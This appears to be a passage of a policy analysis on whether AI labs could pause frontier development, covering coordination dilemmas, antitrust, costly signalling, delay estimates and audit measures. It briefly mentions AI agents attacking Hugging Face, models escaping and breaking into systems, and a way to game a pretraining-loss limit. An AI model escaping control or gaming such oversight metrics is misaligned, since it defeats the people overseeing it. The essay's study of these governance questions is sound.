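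A military customer might go further and ask for a version that has practiced on thousands of hacking exercises. Training it would be frontier development in the field where OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level. The lab should treat this as a request to end the pause and judge it by the conditions it has already set for resuming.

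## Could labs pause together so that officials have no rival to back?

A joint pause would leave officials with no American rival to back, but only if every lab with a competitive model joined and stayed in. The labs did not come close to such a pause in 2026. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. An agreement to stop development might break antitrust law.

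### Who would be left to supply the government?

The American labs with competitive models are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). If all five paused, Chinese developers would keep going. The Pentagon won't run classified work on Chinese models, so Chinese progress would make officials angrier without giving them a new supplier.

If the labs paused together, angry officials would have to press all of them to resume, pay a smaller American company to catch up, or start a government program. Each of these would take longer than moving a contract to a rival lab. Officials would also find it hard to punish five suppliers at once while their own agencies depend on them.

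But officials need only one lab that is still training to replace those that paused. If each of the five labs has a 90 percent chance of staying in the pause, and they decide independently, the chance that all five stay is 59 percent. The last lab still training would also have the most to gain from continuing, since it would be the only American company offering the government better models.

Fear of China limits how long a joint pause could last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely partly on distilling American models and using American algorithms. If they closed the gap at a steady rate, a three-month joint halt would shorten the lead by one to two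 months. Officials might accept that, but a year-long halt would eliminate the lead.

### The labs' dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table applies this to two labs, using invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

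| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Lab A continues | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 6 by continuing and 5 by pausing. If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs continue and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both paused.

Officials can create this dilemma. Suppose that when one lab pauses alone, steering takes 2 points from it and gives them to its rival. Without steering, the lone pauser would get 2 and its rival 4. A lab that knew its rival would pause would then prefer to pause too, since each lab gets 5 if both pause, and the labs would need only a reliable way to check on each other. With steering, a lab that continues while its rival pauses gets 6, so each is tempted to continue even if it can see that the other has stopped. A promise from officials not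 to reward the lab that keeps going could therefore matter as much as verification.

Labs also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A lab that breaks the pause gains 1 point now, but if its rival then stops cooperating for good, it loses 2 points in every later round. With these numbers, a lab has no reason to break the pause as long as there is at least a one in three chance of another round each time. AI Futures Project suggests that labs could slow down step by step in this way once they all trust the same risk assessments, but calls the arrangement "very fragile". It would break down if a lab believed that a few months of AI improving itself could give it a permanent lead, since later rounds would no longer matter.

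### What the labs' employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", the employee petition of July 28, tried to escape this dilemma by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

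thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that xAI was conspicuously missing. That was a serious gap, because the Pentagon was already testing xAI's models as a replacement for Claude.

The signers wanted the option of a pause but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This caution probably helped attract senior people, but it also meant no lab had promised to do anything. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the petition was "softpedaling" the danger.

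### Amodei's three steps

On September 12 Amodei made a more definite proposal. In his first essay on pacing, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

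His first step was to put outside evaluators inside each lab, which Anthropic committed to at once. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked those agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

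Only the second step would deal with domestic rivals. It might also be easier to defend to officials than a joint halt, because every supplier's models would keep improving, though more slowly.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. But a company that agrees the industry should slow down doesn't have to change anything until someone sets a limit, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

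### An accord without a speed limit

Trump did want the companies to agree on something, and on September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

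The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They also cover models that break into systems they weren't meant to enter.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
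- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" None of the four layers requires a company to train less, wait longer between models or stop at a certain level of capability.

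The companies did press ahead. OpenAI announced a range of new products on the day of the signing, four days after halting training of its most capable models. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had stronger models.

Still, the accord could help a lab that pauses. If its auditors find a problem in a training run and the lab stops to fix it, the lab can tell officials that it is doing what the president asked. Officials would find it awkward to reward a rival that had signed the same promise and ignored a similar problem.

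### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

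Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a lab's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation and end in triple damages.

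The government has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. An AI pause is meant to make time for a safety improvement, while the carmakers' agreement delayed one, but both are agreements among competitors not to move faster than each other.

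Felstead also discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which one lab's failed safety test would lead other labs to pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself and high if the labs make a formal agreement. In between is a version where each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend but still lets one company's failure hold back another's products. The terms that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for restarting, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

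Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid AI subscriptions less valuable. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. It also quotes his statement that some talks would need a waiver, as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings.

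The case may fail, since executives who praise an idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to carry it out, and the companies kept releasing models. But the plaintiffs can also cite some private contact. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Waivers, standards and separate decisions

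Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin work. AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", and Sacks had already told the labs not to expect favors in return for slowing down.

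The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure a lab about federal prosecutors, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could protect the labs from all three by passing an exemption.

Labs might also be able to pause together under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress designed it mainly to increase production, so lawyers would have to argue that slowing AI development serves the same purpose.

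Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is plausible for shared research or testing methods, but less so for an agreement to pause.

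A law requiring every developer to stop when its models reach a certain capability would largely remove the problem, as Felstead notes, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The law would also bind the lab that officials might otherwise reward. Labs can lobby together for such a law, and the consumers who sued say they don't object to that.

Without a law, the safest course is for each lab to decide separately. The consumers suing the labs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Each lab could publish its own conditions for pausing and apply them to its own evidence. If a government tester warned every lab about the same danger in the same week, several might stop without promising each other anything. A lab that wants to be safe should avoid saying that it will pause if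 its rivals do, because that sounds like an offer. Anthropic made almost exactly that statement in June.

Separate pauses would be less reliable, because any lab could restart without breaking a promise. They could still help for a few weeks, which wouldn't give officials enough time to switch suppliers.

### How could the government pace every lab?

AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow down all American labs, beginning with the simplest:

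- A temporary pause. The government could require labs to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training.
- Minimum shares of computing power. A lab might have to spend 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. It would publish the results of that research and most of the code, so that secretly improving its own models this way would help its competitors too.
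- A limit on which models can help with AI research. For example, labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a much weaker version of this.
- A maximum level of risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each lab's work, and the lab would have to stay below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

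The group recommends the second or third option as a step toward the fourth, which it considers best if the government could carry it out well. A risk limit would let a lab move faster once it could show that this was safe.

After what happened to Anthropic in 2026, a lab worried about steering might still reasonably prefer limits on computing power, even though they are cruder than risk estimates. The limits apply equally to every company, and an auditor can check them by measuring how the computers are used. Risk estimates depend on judgment, and the proposal admits that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The first two options also let labs keep serving defense customers during a slowdown.

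All of these options need a government willing to use them. Until Trump or Congress changes position, the options are mainly useful as a detailed proposal for labs to support.

### Does pacing protect incumbents?

Many critics think the leading labs want to slow AI development to keep competitors out. The administration made this accusation in its "moat-digging" remark, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar complaint about Amodei's earlier proposals for regulation. It compares the proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to keep cheap generic drugs off the market.

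Whether the accusation is fair depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders stop, smaller companies can catch up. If a rule stops everyone where they are, the leaders keep their advantage, continue selling their best models and save the cost of training new ones. They would profit from such a rule even if they supported it for honest reasons.

A fairer rule would limit only models more capable than the current best, so challengers could still catch up. It would also have an end date and bar the labs from discussing prices or customers. These terms would make the accusation less convincing, but they would also let officials help a challenger reach the frontier during the pause, which would leave the leaders with a new competitor.

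### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists managed a joint pause in 1974. They had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July, a committee of 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

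Several of the committee's members were leaders in the field and were giving up their own experiments. The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers everywhere appear to have followed it. It did not restrict most of biology, and scientists knew from the start that a conference would soon decide what came next.

About 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976, NIH turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed the rules over the following years as the fears faded.

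The biologists had a clear way to end their pause because they could agree on how to contain bacteria. AI labs don't yet have an agreed way to contain a frontier model, as the escapes of 2026 showed. The biologists also depended largely on public funding, so one agency, the NIH, could enforce common rules by withholding grants. It wanted the precautions and had no reason to move money to a less careful researcher.

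Asilomar didn't restrain every government. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their country was secretly building a large biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering. An American official who doubts that China would join an AI pause could fairly cite this.

Commercial pressure was also much weaker in 1974. Genentech, the first company founded to use the technique, didn't exist until April 1976. The rules became harder to uphold once scientists were racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified for such work. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with an approved version. AI labs would start a pause with far more money at stake than the researchers had in 1974.

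## Would these measures weaken the pause?

Some of these measures would. A pause is weaker if it slows dangerous development less or persuades fewer people that the danger is real. Continuing defense work and pausing together with rivals mainly make a pause less persuasive, because they reduce what any lab gives up by pausing, even one that doesn't believe its own warnings. Evidence from government testers, however, helps sincere labs much more than bluffing ones. Some pauses do little to slow development even without these measures. By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

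### How much does a training delay slow?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay has a median effect of 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the model, which treats AI progress as a loop. A lab's research effort depends on how many experiments it can run and on its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing them. Research effort raises software efficiency, the amount of capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing. That produces better AI, which takes over more of the coding and eventually the choice of experiments, so research effort rises again. The central equation is:

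dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

Here S is software efficiency, RE is research effort, and β measures how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out.

Postponing a pretraining run stops very little of this loop. Researchers keep experimenting with the models they have, so S keeps rising, and when training starts in January the new model benefits from what they learned in the meantime. Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues during the delay, as Anthropic says it does.

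There is good reason to doubt the exact number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized an earlier version of the model as far too sensitive to whether growth in the length of tasks AI can handle is assumed to keep accelerating. Changing that assumption could move the predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Then, in November, progress was faster than the model had predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of help from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance.

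A model can be wrong about dates and still be useful for comparing two schedules. The 2-to-3-day figure depends less on the dates than on whether progress requires newly pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later stages of training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, postponing pretraining would hardly slow progress. But they also see "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's pretraining results over the past year or so, which suggests that pretraining still contributes a lot. If the next big gains depend on it, the real delay could be much closer to six weeks.

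Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is consistent with Lifland's view, because Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland about when dangerous AI will arrive. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would halve that lead but postpone the danger by only a few days.

The work Anthropic does during the delay may do more good than the delay itself. Constantin reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security and alignment could make the next model safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. But a training delay alone is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing would provide, or the many years Lifland thinks it would take to reduce the risk to a very low level.

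### Slowing research without taking models from customers

Other kinds of slowdown do better in the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the table, "automated AI research" means AI that can fully replace a lab's human researchers, and "automated office work" means AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Slowdown | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days |
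| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated office work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated office work |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 | About a year |

The first three estimates are Lifland's. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last, a rough estimate for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

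A short wait can cause a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

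These estimates are useful to a lab that fears a backlash. A waiting period limits what the lab does with a new model internally, but a defense agency could still receive that model as soon as it is ready. If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows dangerous development more than its six-week training delay does, and gives officials much less to complain about. The wait would still delay later models, so officials might eventually object. The estimates assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place as AI takes over more of its research, but so far the company has called it an experiment.

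A limit on computing power would be more noticeable, but it could leave the lab with more capacity for its customers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the limit with the wait, because the limit slows research immediately and the wait has lasting benefits.

### When does a pause show that a lab means it?

Even a pause that barely slows development might convince officials, rivals and the public that a danger is real. The pause would be a costly signal, an action that conveys information because someone insincere would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires.

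The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see the applicant's education. If studying is easier for able people, a certain level of education can be worth the effort only for them. Employers can then treat that level as a sign of ability, even if the education taught the applicants nothing useful.

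The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments that want to show they are willing to fight. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two methods. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that its citizens would punish it for breaking. A lab that pauses sinks costs by giving up revenue and part of its lead. If it also publishes conditions for restarting, it ties its hands.

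A pause separates sincere labs from bluffers when its cost to the sincere lab is below the benefit of being believed, and its cost to the bluffer is above it. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either lab:

| Situation | Cost to the sincere lab | Cost to the bluffer | Who pauses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pause | 6 | 14 | Only the sincere lab |
| Something cuts both costs by 5 | 1 | 9 | Both |
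| Something cuts only the sincere lab's cost by 5 | 1 | 14 | Only the sincere lab |

If both kinds of lab would pause, an official who sees a pause can't tell which kind of lab is pausing. In this example, the lab can lower the cost of its pause somewhat, because the bluffer still won't pause as long as both costs fall by less than 4. A single measure might therefore do no harm, even though several together make bluffing worthwhile.

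The example depends on a bluffer losing more by pausing than a sincere lab does. There is reason to expect this, because a lab that thinks its next model may be uncontrollable doesn't expect to earn much from it, while a bluffer gives up the full profit it expects from selling the model. But a lab whose training run is going badly also gives up little, whatever it believes about safety, so a pause is more convincing from a lab that is clearly ahead.

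In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) sees the labs' warnings as marketing and a bid for favorable rules. Critics who share this view would say that the example sets the benefit of being believed too low. If that benefit were 15 instead of 10, the bluffer would pause even if it lost 14 by pausing. A lab could respond by supporting rules that don't favor it, which would reduce what a bluffer could gain.

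A pause is also weaker evidence of sincerity when circumstances force it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances. A pause after a serious accident is a forced decision, since a lab that was bluffing would probably pause too. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what the company believes. Anthropic's November delay, which no incident prompted, is stronger evidence of sincerity.

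### The alarm theory in fiction

The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines a very costly signal. In the story, set in spring 2026, Anthropic stops training new models and gives no date for resuming, though customers can still use Claude. Analysts put the loss in the company's value at $150 billion to $250 billion. A bill to stop data center construction gains supporters in Congress, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. A fictional analyst says it's hard to dismiss the company's concern for safety as public relations "when it costs you two hundred billion dollars".

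The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how anyone would react. Its officials never consider moving a contract to a rival, which is the danger a real lab would have to plan for. But the plot clearly illustrates the alarm theory, which is that people who ignore a company's warnings will take notice when it gives up a fortune. The imagined pause also leaves existing services running, so the alarm doesn't depend on cutting anyone off.

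A commenter on the story objects that a real Anthropic pause would look different, because something specific would have frightened the company and it would publish evidence that could frighten other specialists too. The commenter quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, it would be essential to develop "compelling evidence" of this.

The objection is a good one, because a costly signal shows only that a lab is sincere. Anthropic could give up $200 billion and still be wrong about the danger. Officials who already believe the company is sincere would learn little from a bigger sacrifice but might learn a lot from a test result. The sacrifice matters more to officials who suspect a trick.

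### Which measures would help a bluffer?

Government testing helps the sincere lab most, because a bluffer has no real danger for testers to find. Testers make mistakes, but the signal can still work. Suppose a confirmed danger spares a lab 5 points of backlash, and the tester is as accurate as the one in the earlier Bayes example, which confirmed 64 percent of real dangers and 11 percent of false ones. The sincere lab's average loss then falls from 6 to 2.8, while the bluffer's falls only from 14 to about 13.5.

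Briefing officials does less to favor sincere labs over bluffing ones. Any lab can request a meeting and describe a frightening model, so a meeting alone would soften officials' reaction to a bluffing lab as much as to a sincere one. A briefing favors the sincere lab only if it includes logs and test results that officials can check.

A lab that is bluffing can also cite adversaries as its reason for pausing, since spies target every frontier lab. And if a sincere lab is mainly worried about losing control of its AI, citing adversaries would mean making the sacrifice of a pause while sending the wrong message.

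A lab that continues defense work during a pause keeps revenue it could otherwise lose, so pausing costs it less whether it is sincere or bluffing. This weakens the signal more if the lab earns much of its income from the government. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was small for a company of its size, so a long pause would still be expensive even if it kept such a contract.

A joint pause reduces each lab's sacrifice much further, because no participant loses ground to the others. Joining one therefore reveals less about a lab's beliefs than stopping alone. Rivals that stopped separately, each on its own evidence, would be more persuasive, because several companies would have reached the same conclusion and accepted a loss to act on it. But a joint pause would slow development more than one lab could by itself, so a lab that mainly wants to gain time should accept the weaker signal.

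Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. A pause that lets secret military development continue would be poor evidence of that, even if it satisfied the Pentagon.

### A limited pause that lasts, or a strict one that collapses?

A lab could avoid all these compromises by stopping everything at once, but it might restart within weeks if officials turned to a rival, customers left and employees resigned. A limited pause might do more good if the lab could keep it up.

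Suppose a strict pause stops all of a lab's progress but collapses after six weeks. A limited pause that slows progress by 30 percent would set the lab back by the same amount after 20 weeks, and by more than 15 weeks after a year. But its restrictions have to affect the work that drives progress. If a training delay slows progress by only 6 percent, as Lifland's estimate implies, the lab would have to continue it for nearly two years to match six weeks of a complete stop. This calculation is crude, since a long delay in pretraining would probably harm research more per month than a short one.

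Anthropic's history offers some support for modest promises. Trent points out that in February 2026 the company dropped its firm commitment to pause. Critics now cite this as evidence that its warnings are marketing. Anthropic might have done better to make a weaker commitment and keep it.

A collapse can also undo some of the slowing. Researchers may keep discovering better methods during a pause in training, then apply them all at once when it ends and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this backlog an overhang and warn that someone could also steal the unused methods. A theft would embarrass a lab that had justified its pause as protection against theft. In their view, an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and lifting the limits gradually makes that less likely.

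The best argument against a limited pause is that it could replace a stronger one. Officials might decide that the labs had dealt with the problem, and employees who wanted a real halt might stop pressing for it. Larsen and colleagues consider this danger when discussing limits on pretraining, and conclude that an incomplete standard is still probably worth having because labs could add to it later. This argument is more convincing for a rule with an outside judge than for a private promise, which the lab can loosen as easily as tighten.

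### Three safeguards

A lab can limit how much these measures weaken its pause by fixing the pause's scope, publishing its conditions for restarting, and letting outsiders check both.

Fixing the scope means saying precisely which work will stop. A lab that says only "We have paused training" could still be using its computers to run experiments for the next model. The website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capabilities work broadly, as any use of computing that helps make AI more capable, including work that also improves safety. The definition covers experiments on algorithms, the preparation of training data, and the lab's own use of models for these purposes. A paused lab could adopt this definition and name defense work as an exception with its own limit on computing power.

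Restart conditions should let outsiders judge whether the lab has met them. Anthropic's conditions don't yet allow this. Johnson reports that the test is whether the company is "satisfied" with its progress by January, and nobody outside the company can tell what that would take.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more measurable approach in November. Each lab would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

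Loss is useful because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. A lab could also cheat by inflating a model's loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity, a common way of expressing loss, would be infinite. An auditor would easily notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

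Published conditions make a pause more convincing because breaking them would damage the lab's reputation. But a lab that expected to win everything soon would care less about its reputation and might break them anyway. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage argues that Amodei wouldn't fake a pause now, because he would lose people's trust for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to report their computing use in documents where false statements carry penalties, such as financial disclosures.

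Dean and Larsen also describe how an outsider could check those reports. The lab would log who ran each piece of computing work, on which chips and for what purpose. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the share of computing that went to capabilities research, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside that category. An auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat, though no lab has tested this. Such reports could address the suspicion that Anthropic had merely moved its computers from pretraining to other kinds of training.

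*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a simpler check for waiting periods. The lab computes a hash of a new model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and files it with an auditor. The lab can then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days have passed. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to stop a model that is already causing damage. A paused lab could file a hash of its newest model on the first day of the pause and of every version it later gives to defense customers, so an auditor could tell which versions were new. A hash can't reveal a model the lab never registered, so the auditor would also need the computing logs.

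These checks should place little burden on a sincere lab, but they would make a fake pause much harder to maintain. Measures against a backlash narrow the gap in burden between sincere labs and those faking a pause, and these checks could restore some of it. The table below shows the trade-offs for each measure.

| Measure | Backlash it might prevent | What it could cost the pause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
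| Brief security agencies first | Officials condemn a halt they learned about from the news | Officials press the lab to continue, or ask for the model it stopped developing | Published restart conditions, so that the lab can't quietly change them at an agency's request |
| Let government testers present the evidence | Officials suspect hype or hidden technical trouble | The lab keeps running a dangerous model, and later pauses seem to need a tester's approval | Fixed scope that allows testing only on isolated machines, and a policy that lets the lab pause on its own findings |
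| Explain the halt as protection against adversaries | Officials say the pause helps China | Officials expect training to resume once security improves, and overlook doubts about control | Published restart conditions, with a separate one for each reason |
| Continue defense work on existing models | Military users complain and agencies change suppliers | Fine-tuning turns into new development, and bluffers find it cheaper to pause | Fixed scope, with outside tests of every tuned model for new general abilities |
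| Pause jointly with rivals | Officials move work to another American lab | The least willing lab sets the terms, and joining reveals less about each lab's sincerity | Outside verification of every lab's computing, through arrangements that antitrust law allows |
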